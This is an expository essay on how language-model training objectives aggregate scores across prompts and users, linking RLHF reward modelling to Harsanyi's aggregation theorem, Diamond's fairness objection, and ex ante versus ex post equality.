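# Ex Ante and Ex Post Aggregation of Objectives Across Prompts and Users

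## What a training objective averages: scores, prompts and users

Developers who train a language model must choose among possible versions of it. One version may be more helpful than another but also more harmful, or serve most users well and a few badly. Aggregation is the rule that turns such mixed judgements into a single ranking. Economists have studied the same problem for whole societies since the 1950s, and they distinguish two ways of solving it when outcomes are uncertain. To apply an ex ante criterion, they calculate how well each person can expect to fare on average, then evaluate those expectations together. To apply an ex post criterion, they evaluate how everyone fares in each possible outcome, then average those evaluations. For a language model, the uncertainty is about which prompt comes next and which user sends it.

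A prompt is the text that a user sends, and a response is the text that the model produces. The model samples its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Researchers therefore treat the trained model as a policy π, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y.

### From comparisons to scores

The classic method for shaping a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good answers to get a starting model, π₀. Second, they sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a human labeller which is better, and use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x. Third, they adjust the policy so that its responses earn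 high scores.

The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

Pr(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the collected comparisons. This amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

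### The standard objective

Few developers care about one quality alone. If labellers compare responses separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and other objectives, each objective i gets its own reward model rᵢ. (Some safety researchers, among them Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, fit a separate cost model for harm.) The developer attaches a weight wᵢ to each reward model and looks for the policy that maximises

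J(π) = average over prompts x of { average over responses y from π of Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀ at x) }.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) starts from a slightly more general form of this objective and describes the approach as widely used. Its weights are non-negative and add up to one. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) is a fixed-weight sum. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model, π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of π₀, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

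The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Kim and colleagues use this to rewrite J(π) as Σᵢ wᵢ × (the average of rᵢ over all prompts and responses), minus the average penalty. Averaging each objective over the prompts and then adding gives the same result as adding up the objectives on each prompt and then averaging, so the ex ante and ex post criteria coincide for a fixed-weight sum.

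A weighted sum of scores lets a good score make up for a bad one. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, a response that scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second gets 0.5, the same as a response that scores 0.5 on both. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises linear aggregation because several marginally positive rewards can hide a critically low one. Averaging over prompts also lets a high score on one prompt make up for a low score on another.

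It is less obvious why a developer should ever have to trade one prompt against another. If the policy could take any form at all, there would be no need. Write r for the whole weighted sum. The policy that maximises J is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Only scores for prompt x appear on the right-hand side, so the best policy is simply the best one on each prompt. Real networks are less flexible, because one set of parameters produces the responses to every prompt and a change that helps on one can hurt on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observed this during a run of direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues that pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation examples. The overall loss fell, yet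 for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than at the start. Loss here measures fit to labellers' choices, so the figure does not reveal how much any user would have minded, but it does show that training makes trades between prompts.

### The prompt offset

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant b(x) to every score for prompt x therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. This constant is the prompt offset, and within-prompt comparisons cannot determine it, however many there are. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way, and show that equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal policy. This is because, in the formula above for the optimal policy, the factor exp(b(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator and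 Z(x), and cancels.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a sharper result for the average score without the penalty. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one equals a · r(x, y) + b(x), where r is the other function and a is positive and the same for every prompt. The offset b(x) doesn't affect the ranking because it adds the same amount to every policy's average score. Multiplying the scores on only one prompt by ten would leave every labeller's ranking of responses unchanged, but it would change how the objective trades off that prompt against the others.

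In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100 units, and a rival improves two other prompts by 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours the rival by two to one. Bradley–Terry fitting does better than a count because it estimates the size of a gap from how often labellers agree. But Whitfill and Slocum doubt that agreement measures importance, since nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. Real datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate how often labellers agree on that pair.

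The levels of reward scores carry some information across prompts, even when the fitting procedure does nothing to make them comparable. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to score responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled the responses to all the prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept responses had a mean rating between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the mean score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of responses within any prompt, but the mean rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls came from models whose developers had used only pairwise comparisons.

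That is weaker than a guarantee. A reward model can rank responses to the same prompt well and still predict prompts' mean ratings poorly. In a companion experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a target for each prompt's mean rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the target was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool were rated 0.12 points lower.

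### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

So far the weighted sum is only a convenient formula. The best-known argument that a rational society has to use one comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The argument concerns prospects, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and has three premises.

- Each individual satisfies expected utility: there is a utility function for that individual such that he or she prefers whichever prospect has the higher probability-weighted average of utility.
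- Society's preferences satisfy expected utility too.
- Society respects the ex ante Pareto principle. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is society, and if all prefer one, society prefers it.

Expected utility in turn rests on axioms of rational choice. The most important one here is the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking.

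From these premises it follows that the social value of any prospect p is

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ(p) is individual i's expected utility and the weights aᵢ are constants. In the version that Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give, the indifference half of the Pareto principle is enough for the formula, though it allows weights of any sign. All the weights can be positive if society also prefers an option whenever at least one person prefers it and everyone else is at worst indifferent.

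The proof starts with the list U(p) of everyone's expected utilities under a prospect p. If two prospects yield the same list, every individual is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto principle society is too. Social value therefore depends on the prospect only through the list, and W(p) = F(U(p)) for some function F. Suppose a lottery delivers p with probability λ and q otherwise. By expected utility, each person values it at λUᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)Uᵢ(q), and society values it at λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q). So F(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λF(u) + (1 − λ)F(v) for any two lists u and v that prospects can produce. A function that preserves mixtures like this must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The formula for society's value of the lottery uses the independence axiom, which the economist Peter Diamond attacked in 1967 with an example about fair lotteries.

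Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the theorem for artificial agents that serve several objectives or several people, and stresses that the same weights must apply in every state and under every policy. The theorem does not determine the weights, however. They need not be equal, and doubling one person's utility function while halving that person's weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that its premises conflict once people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities.

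The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of welfare. Each utility function summarises a person's choices among gambles, and it need not measure how well off that person is. Mongin and Pivato find the objection logically sound but not decisive, since further axioms can connect these utilities to welfare.

### From people to reward models

Applying the theorem to training requires counterparts for its uncertain outcomes, which are easy to find, and for its individuals. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003) prove a version for a fixed list of possible states with fixed probabilities pⱼ, in which a prospect assigns an outcome xⱼ to each state j. With an added condition that treats all individuals alike, they derive the double sum Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ Uᵢ(xⱼ). If a state is a prompt and a prospect is a policy, this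 sum has the same form as the training objective without its penalty. Whitfill and Slocum also treat prompts as states, but they use only the developer's preferences. Their result therefore supports the average over prompts, but the sum over individuals needs Harsanyi's.

Researchers have interpreted the individuals in Harsanyi's theorem in two ways, one of which treats each reward function as an individual. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) compares merging reward functions to merging the utilities of different agents, and cites Harsanyi for the view that maximising a fixed linear combination of the functions is Pareto-optimal when they are correct. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an analogous theorem for reinforcement learning, where the set of possible histories can be infinite and Harsanyi's original theorem is not guaranteed to hold.

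The other way is to count the users themselves. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use Harsanyi's theorem to justify a reward model that represents the population's average utility. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's concern lotteries. This difference matters because a Bradley–Terry score reflects how often people choose one definite response over another, and fitting it does not ensure that its average predicts which gambles those people would accept.

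Aouad and colleagues also show that standard fitting can give the higher score to a response that is worse on average for the population. Suppose that 70% of users gain 1 unit from a response, relative to some alternative, and 30% lose 10. The average effect is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the alternative is better on average. But if each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks the response 73% of the time and the second almost never, so the response wins about 51% of all comparisons. A single reward model fitted to those comparisons gives it the higher score. A larger loss for the minority would hardly change that percentage. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real people, the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of comparisons, and their alternative estimator cut this to 8%. The sum that a developer maximises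 may therefore differ from the one in Harsanyi's theorem, even setting aside fairness.

### Two policies and a thousand prompts

This example assumes that the scores are free of those measurement problems. A service has 100 users, and each sends 10 prompts. Policy P scores 0.80 on all 1,000 prompts. Policy Q scores 0.85 on 990 of them and −3 on the other 10. These scores already combine the objectives with fixed weights, and both policies have the same drift penalty. Q's mean score is (990 × 0.85 − 10 × 3)/1,000 = 0.8115, compared with 0.80 for P, so Q ranks higher under the standard objective.

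How to interpret the −3 depends on the prompt offset. If we add 4 to every score on the ten bad prompts, P scores 4.80 there and Q scores 1.00. The gap on each of those prompts is still 3.80, and Q still leads on the overall mean by 0.0115. But Q no longer has a score below 0.85, and its ten failures now look like its best results. Calling them harmful requires assuming that a score of −3 means the same thing on every prompt. The example makes that assumption, but pairwise comparisons alone would not support it.

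The ten bad prompts might come from ten different users (case 1) or all from one user (case 2).

| | Mean over all prompts | Lowest average for any user | Users whose average is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Policy Q, case 1 | 0.8115 | 0.465 | 10 |
| Policy Q, case 2 | 0.8115 | −3 | 1 |

In case 1, each of the ten affected users gets nine good responses and one bad one. In case 2, one user gets only bad responses, while the other 99 do slightly better than they would under P. The mean is 0.8115 in both cases. Policy Q would lose its lead only if the score on the ten bad prompts fell below −4.15, and this threshold is the same whether those prompts come from ten users or one.

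## Diamond's objection: why equal totals may not be equally good

An equally weighted sum of utilities does not reflect who gets the benefits or who had a chance of getting them. Peter Diamond objected to this in a 1967 comment, where he challenged the second premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that society's preferences satisfy expected utility.

The example involves two people, A and B, who have equal claims to one unit of an indivisible good and would benefit equally from it. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, present the example as a government's choice between giving the good to A outright and tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it.

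| | If heads | If tails | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A gets it | A gets it | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | A gets it | B gets it | 50% | 50% |

If the good is worth 1 to whoever receives it, both policies have a total expected utility of 1, so Harsanyi's sum ranks them equally. Diamond preferred the coin because, in the phrase that Mongin and Pivato quote, it gives B a "fair shake". The economist Robert Strotz had already used similar examples to raise a paradox about just income distribution, but Diamond used the case to argue against Harsanyi.

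The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose users A and B want incompatible things, so that any policy can serve only one of them well, and serving either earns the same score. The fixed-weight sum is then the same for a policy that always favours A as for a coin toss between that policy and one that always favours B.

### The argument step by step

Option a gives the good to A for certain, option b gives it to B for certain, and the coin toss is ½a + ½b. Harsanyi's premises lead to indifference as follows.

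1. A and B have equal claims, so society is indifferent between a and b.
2. By the independence axiom, society stays indifferent if we mix each of them half and half with a. It is therefore indifferent between ½a + ½a and ½a + ½b.
3. The mixture ½a + ½a gives A the good however the coin lands, so it is the same as a.
4. Society is therefore indifferent between a and the coin toss.

Step 2 leaves out fairness because the axiom lets society evaluate what happens on tails without considering what would have happened on heads. Considered alone, the tails outcome is equally good whether A or B gets the good. For Diamond, it matters that B gets the good on tails because A would have gotten it on heads.

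The ex ante Pareto principle doesn't rank the two policies, because A prefers the first and B prefers the coin. Someone who sides with Diamond can therefore keep that principle, and can also accept that each individual satisfies expected utility. But they must give up more than the independence axiom for society. Mongin and Pivato point out that a weaker principle, statewise dominance, leads to the same indifference. It holds that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the uncertainty resolves. On heads the two policies have the same outcome, and on tails exactly one person gets the good under either. Diamond's preference therefore conflicts with statewise dominance, which many people who doubt expected utility would still like to keep.

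Step 1 requires comparing how well off different people are. As Sen observed, the example is compelling only if we can say that A and B are equally well off when they have the good, and equally well off when they don't. Harsanyi's sum requires less, since we only have to compare the sizes of gains and losses.

Diamond's preference has some support in legal history. Epstein and Segal recount the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because a draw puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality and oppression. Only the first reason supports Diamond, because the second concerns the bad choices that officials make when they can pick favourites, and an expected utility calculation can include those like any other consequence.

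### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi's first reply, in 1975, was that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual, and that welfare economists are not exempt from them. Sen retorted that this begs the question of what those standards are. Mongin and Pivato agree, and add that we should use cases like Diamond's to test whether the axioms of expected utility are requirements of rationality.

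The second reply was that the coin is unnecessary. A "great lottery of life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being born as A or as B, and Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be any fairer. The reply draws on his thought experiment of an impartial observer, who evaluates a society without knowing which of its members they will be. An observer with an equal chance of being A or B has a 50% chance of the good under either policy.

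Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, show that this reply rests on a further assumption. They separate identity lotteries, which determine whom the observer becomes, from outcome lotteries, which are the risks that people face in their actual lives. The observer must satisfy independence for identity lotteries, and each individual must satisfy it for outcome lotteries. When the observer imagines being a given person, he or she must also adopt that person's preferences. If no outcome lottery is unanimously preferred to another, these conditions imply that the observer values a policy at

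z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where zᵢ is the probability of becoming person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility under the policy, and φᵢ is an increasing function that need not be a straight line.

The shape of φᵢ depends on how the observer compares the two kinds of lottery. Grant and colleagues prove that every φᵢ is concave, so that extra expected utility counts for less the more a person already has, exactly when the observer prefers real life chances to imaginary accidents of birth. If the observer is indifferent between them, the functions are straight lines and the observer's rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum. If φ is the square root for both people, giving the good to A is worth ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, and tossing a coin is worth ½√0.5 + ½√0.5 ≈ 0.71. Harsanyi's second reply works only for someone who is already indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, which Diamond's supporters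 are not.

Epstein and Segal respond differently, by accepting that natural luck can replace a coin toss. One of Harsanyi's examples was a programme to redistribute genes at random, which hardly anyone would consider fairer than leaving them alone. Epstein and Segal agree, because genes are already distributed by chance and a second draw would add nothing. They respond with a transplant case, in which surgeons can exchange organs without cost or risk and one person's organ fails. Society could leave the failed organ where it is, or force someone chosen at random to swap organs with the patient. Harsanyi's sum is the same for both options, since one person ends up with the failed organ either way, but a rule that respects the first draw rejects the swap.

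Epstein and Segal's response leaves open when a natural lottery has already given people a fair chance. Suppose that the army must draft one of two people, who differ only in eye colour, and always takes the one with green eyes. Viewed from before their birth, nature chose the conscript at random, but viewed from today, the green-eyed person never had a chance of avoiding service. Their model does not determine which starting point is right. Anyone who appeals to the random sampling of a language model's responses would face a similar question.

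### A social ranking that favours the coin

Someone who rejects the independence axiom for society needs another rule, and Epstein and Segal derive one. They keep expected utility for individuals and the stronger form of the Pareto principle, which makes all of Harsanyi's weights positive. They also assume continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when probabilities change slightly. They replace independence with two new axioms.

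- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between αp + (1 − α)q and (1 − α)p + αq, for any probability α.
- **Randomisation preference.** If society is indifferent between p and q, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, society strictly prefers ½p + ½q to p.

In Diamond's case, mixture symmetry implies that a lottery giving A a two-thirds chance of the good is as good as one giving B a two-thirds chance. Under randomisation preference, tossing a fair coin is better than giving the good to either person for certain. Together with the other axioms, these two imply that an even lottery is better than any uneven one.

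The theorem is that preferences satisfy all these conditions if and only if society ranks prospects by a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities,

W(u) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. The second property means that the halfway point between two different but equally good lists of utilities is better than either list. Applied to expected utilities, it produces the preference for the coin. The quadratic form produces mixture symmetry, because for any quadratic W

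W(αu + (1 − α)v) − W((1 − α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)[W(u) − W(v)].

If u and v are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, so swapping the probabilities makes no difference.

A simple member of this family for two people is W = λ(u_A² + u_B²) + 2u_A·u_B, where 0 ≤ λ < 1. Setting λ = ½ gives these values for Diamond's case.

| Lottery | Expected utilities (A, B) | Sum | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the good outright | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
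| A has a 75% chance | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Fair coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |

Only the order of the values in the last column matters. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of the sum and the preference for the coin disappears. With λ = ½, W equals 3m² − s, where m is the mean of the two expected utilities and s is their variance. The variance term penalises unequal prospects. W is an ex ante criterion, so it doesn't reflect that one person will end up without the good even after a fair toss.

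The theorem depends heavily on mixture symmetry, which narrows the choice to quadratic functions. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that any strictly quasi-concave function would express a concern for fair chances. They defend mixture symmetry on the grounds that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. Someone who likes a bottle of wine and a steak equally may still care whether a meal is two-thirds wine and one-third steak or the reverse, because the two are consumed together. But a lottery that awards one or the other never gives that person both, so there is less reason to care which prize has the higher probability. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen's doubt about whether Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare applies equally to a quadratic function of them.

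### Why not toss again?

Suppose the coin lands heads and A wins. Society can now give the good to A or toss again. These look like the same two options as before, so if tossing was better then, it should be better now. The same reasoning applies after the second toss and the third, so nobody ever gets the good. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, credits the economist Peter Hammond with the objection that Diamond's preference leads to inconsistent decisions over time.

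The economist Mark Machina discussed a similar case in 1989. A mother has one present and two children. She could give it to either child but prefers to decide by a random draw. Machina considered her preference rational, although expected utility cannot account for it. If Hammond's charge is right, then after the draw she should refuse to hand over the present and hold another draw instead.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify the assumptions behind such arguments. Consequentialism, in the decision-theoretic sense, requires each choice to depend only on what could still happen. Reduction requires people to rank a multi-stage plan the same as a one-stage option with the same final consequences. Dynamic consistency requires them to carry out the plan they chose at the start. Someone who prefers the coin and satisfies both consequentialism and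 reduction will want to abandon the plan as soon as the coin has landed.

The mother can reject consequentialism. After the draw, she can tell the losing child that both of them had a fair chance, which is a fact about the past. In a passage that *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes, Machina described consequentialism as essentially a version over time of the separability that critics of expected utility already reject. The independence axiom, used at step 2 above, requires society to ignore what would have happened on heads when it evaluates tails, and consequentialism requires the same after the coin has landed. A person who rejects the first requirement has no obvious reason to accept the second.

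Epstein and Segal turn this into a precise rule. After the toss, society ranks its remaining options by how good the whole gamble would have been under each, including the branch that did not occur. If A keeps the good after heads, the whole gamble gave each person a 50% chance, and its value under the function with λ = ½ is 0.75. If society tosses again after heads but lets B keep the good after tails, A's overall chance falls to 25% and B's rises to 75%. The value is then 0.6875, so society should stop at one toss.

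Another of Epstein and Segal's examples shows a drawback of the rule. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. Social welfare is the product of the two utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7.

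Suppose person 1 wins the health. If society applies the product afresh, it abandons its original plan and gives all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 = 30 exceeds 12 × 2 = 24. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, society switches to the function u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives the original plan 172 and the revised one 156. Society then keeps to its original plan, but it does so by giving extra weight to the person who is already better off. Person 2 gets less weight because he or she would have been better off than person 1 on the branch that did not occur. Someone who cares mainly about how people actually end up will find that hard to accept.

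Hammond's remedy was to base decisions only on future possibilities and to judge society by final outcomes. Both positions avoid endless coin tossing, so the charge of inconsistency is no reason to prefer either. They differ on whether a past chance can still justify leaving someone worse off today.

### A device with an unreadable name

Fleurbaey argues against Diamond without appealing to repeated tosses. In his example, a device has a name written on it, and the person named gets the good. If the name is A, using the device is the same as giving the good to A. An impartial evaluator should regard the result as equally good if the name is B. Since the evaluator would make the same judgement whichever name was there, being unable to read the name should not change that judgement.

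Fleurbaey continues that a coin toss is such a device. The laws of motion and the way the coin leaves the hand determine the winner, although nobody knows who it is, so the toss only creates the illusion that both people can win. Using a truly random mechanism instead makes no practical difference, since one person will still win and the other lose. An omniscient evaluator would know the winner's name and be indifferent between the two policies. On this view, an impartial evaluator who knows everything except the winner's name should make the same judgement.

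The step from a readable name to an unreadable one again relies on statewise dominance, here the inference that an uncertain option is no better than a certain one because each of its possible outcomes is no better. Diamond's supporters deny that this follows, so they can reject the step. They also don't have to accept the omniscient evaluator as a guide, because an evaluator who knows every result in advance never has to decide whether to give someone a chance, and so has no occasion to value one.

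Fleurbaey also concedes that we would prefer the coin if A had been chosen for being, say, the niece of the king's butler. Diamond's example does not specify how the government chose A. If an earlier coin toss picked A, Fleurbaey finds it plausible that giving the good to A and tossing a coin now are equivalent. Epstein and Segal could agree, since in their model the earlier toss counts. The argument is therefore most persuasive as a warning that the coin in Diamond's example may appeal to us partly because we suspect that whoever chose A outright was biased.

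### Fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to favor the coin toss without giving up the axiom. Unfair treatment is something that happens to people, so a full description of the outcome should include it. "B goes without the good after losing a fair draw" is then a different outcome from "B goes without the good and never had a chance".

With these richer descriptions, the argument for indifference no longer applies. If the coin lands heads, the outcome is "A gets the good after a fair draw", which is not the same as a. The coin toss is therefore not a mixture of a and b, so step 2 doesn't apply to it. A weighted sum can even favour the toss. If being passed over without a chance lowers B's utility by 0.2, giving the good to A without a toss has a total of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the toss has a total of 1.

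Fleurbaey notes that the independence axiom rules out little once outcomes include the history behind them. Whenever someone appears to violate it, a defender can find some difference in history and write it into the outcomes. The axiom needs a separate rule about which differences are important enough to count before it can forbid anything. Including history also creates a technical problem for Harsanyi's theorem, which requires society to rank every lottery over outcomes. One such lottery delivers "A gets the good after a fair draw" with certainty, but a draw that A is certain to win is not fair.

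The proposal would be hard to apply to the usual training objective, because a reward model's score for a single response cannot reflect that the user might have received a better one, or that another user did.

### Individuals who value a chance

Bradley and Stefánsson explain the value of the coin toss by what it gives A and B. They suggest that a chance of a good is worth having in itself, and that chances, like money, have diminishing marginal value. The first 50% chance of getting the good is then worth more than the second, so it is worth more than half as much as the good itself.

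This makes a preference for the coin compatible with a utilitarian total. Let v(p) be the value to a person of having a chance p of the good, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. The total is 1 if A gets the good and 2v(½) if a coin decides, so the coin is better whenever v(½) exceeds ½. If v(p) = √p, for example, each person's chance is worth about 0.71 and the total is about 1.41. The coin is better here even though the total weights everyone equally and includes no special aversion to inequality.

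Harsanyi's first premise fails here, because expected utility would require v(p) = p for each individual. Society's ranking still conflicts with statewise dominance if the outcomes include only who gets the good. Bradley and Stefánsson don't settle whether we should abandon statewise dominance or, as Broome would, include the chances in the outcomes. They do offer support for their hypothesis that is unrelated to fairness between people, since the hypothesis would also explain why many people prefer a bet with known chances to one with unknown chances.

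Whether a utilitarian planner would toss the coin depends on how people depart from expected utility. Some theories explain caution by assuming that people value a half-chance of the good at less than half the value of the good itself. If v(p) = p², each half-chance is worth 0.25, so the coin's total is 0.5, compared with 1 from giving the good to A. A utilitarian planner would then avoid the coin because of the risk it imposes on both people. A planner who looked only at the person with the worse prospects would still toss it, since each person would get 0.25, whereas giving the good to A would leave the other person with nothing.

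People may also differ in how they value chances. Suppose that v(p) = √p for A and v(p) = p for B, so that both benefit equally from the good itself. The total is then highest when A has a 25% chance and B has a 75% chance, at 1.25 compared with 1.21 for a fair coin. Maximizing a total that includes the value of chances can therefore require a biased lottery between two people with equal claims, whereas Diamond's fair shake was meant to give them the same chance.

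## Ex ante and ex post equality: two orders of judgement

Diamond's coin toss gives two people equal chances but leaves one with nothing. Anyone who cares about equality must decide whether to judge it by people's prospects or by their results. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, call these the "equity of prospects" and the "prospects for equity", and show that the choice matters well beyond coin tosses.

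### Averaging first or judging first

We can write any uncertain policy as a table of utilities, with a row for each person and a column for each state (each way the uncertainty could turn out). A social welfare function W converts a list of utilities, one per person, into a single number. For the ex ante criterion, W(E[u]), we average each row, weighting by the states' probabilities, to find each person's expected utility, then apply W to these averages. For the ex post criterion, E[W(u)], we apply W to each column, then average the results with the same weights. A planner uses either criterion before the uncertainty resolves, despite the name "ex post".

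In one of Adler and Sanchirico's examples, W adds up the square roots of two people's utilities. Jim and June each have a utility of 3.7 for certain. A new policy would give them 4 and 0 in one state, and 9 and 4 in another, equally likely state. Ex post, the two states are worth √4 + √0 = 2 and √9 + √4 = 5, so the policy is worth 3.5. Ex ante, Jim's expected utility is 6.5 and June's is 2, so the policy is worth √6.5 + √2 ≈ 3.96. The status quo is worth 2√3.7 ≈ 3.85 either way because it involves no uncertainty. The policy is therefore better than the status quo ex ante but worse ex post.

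This cannot happen when W is a fixed-weight sum, because the two criteria then always agree. Adler and Sanchirico prove the converse, that the criteria agree about every policy only if W is such a sum, possibly plus a constant. Agreement requires W to preserve mixtures, the property that led to the weighted sum in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Anyone who wants W to reflect inequality must therefore choose between the two criteria.

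Their minimum test for a concern with equality is the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which W must rise whenever a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them. Functions that pass this test differ in how often their ex ante and ex post values diverge. If W is strictly concave, as the sum of square roots is, every policy with uncertain utilities has a higher value ex ante than ex post. The Gini function for two people is three-quarters of the lower utility plus a quarter of the higher. Its ex ante and ex post values differ only if either person could end up better off than the other, since otherwise each person's weight is fixed.

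### Three lotteries

Fleurbaey illustrates the problem with three lotteries, which he takes from Broome and from the economists Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler. A fair coin determines whether Ann and Bob win a prize worth 1.

| Lottery | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities | Gini function, ex ante | Gini function, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
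| Coin toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Harsanyi's sum is 1 for all three lotteries. An ex ante criterion can rank the fixed winner below the other two, but it cannot distinguish the coin toss from the shared fate, because each person has the same expected utility in both.

An ex post criterion that satisfies anonymity cannot distinguish the fixed winner from the coin toss. Anonymity is the condition that "the pattern of well-being in an outcome" matters, not who is at which level (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*). Exactly one person wins in every state of both lotteries, so the pattern is always the same.

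Whether an ex post criterion favours the shared fate depends on W. The Gini function favours it, but the sum of square roots has an expected value of 1 in all three lotteries. Any W that applies the same function f to each person's utility and adds up the results also ranks the lotteries equally, since each has an expected value of f(1) + f(0). Such a W can give extra weight to people who are badly off, but the weight does not depend on whether others are badly off at the same time.

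Fleurbaey suggests that most people intuitively rank the shared fate first, the coin toss second and the fixed winner last. They prefer the coin toss to the fixed winner for the reason Diamond gave, which is that it gives Bob a chance. Broome's reason for preferring the shared fate to the coin toss is that it gives each person the same chance without leaving either worse off than the other. Neither criterion can produce this ranking for any W.

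### Opposite verdicts

With the three lotteries, one criterion ranks options equally where the other ranks one above another. The two criteria can also rank options in opposite orders. In an example that Mongin and Pivato credit to Adler and Sanchirico, society can give A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1 for certain, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 4 while the other gets 0. Total utility is 4 in every case. The coin toss is better ex ante because each person's expected utility is 2, whereas the certain option gives them unequal expected utilities of 3 and 1. But the certain option is better ex post, because 3 and 1 is a more equal result than 4 and 0.

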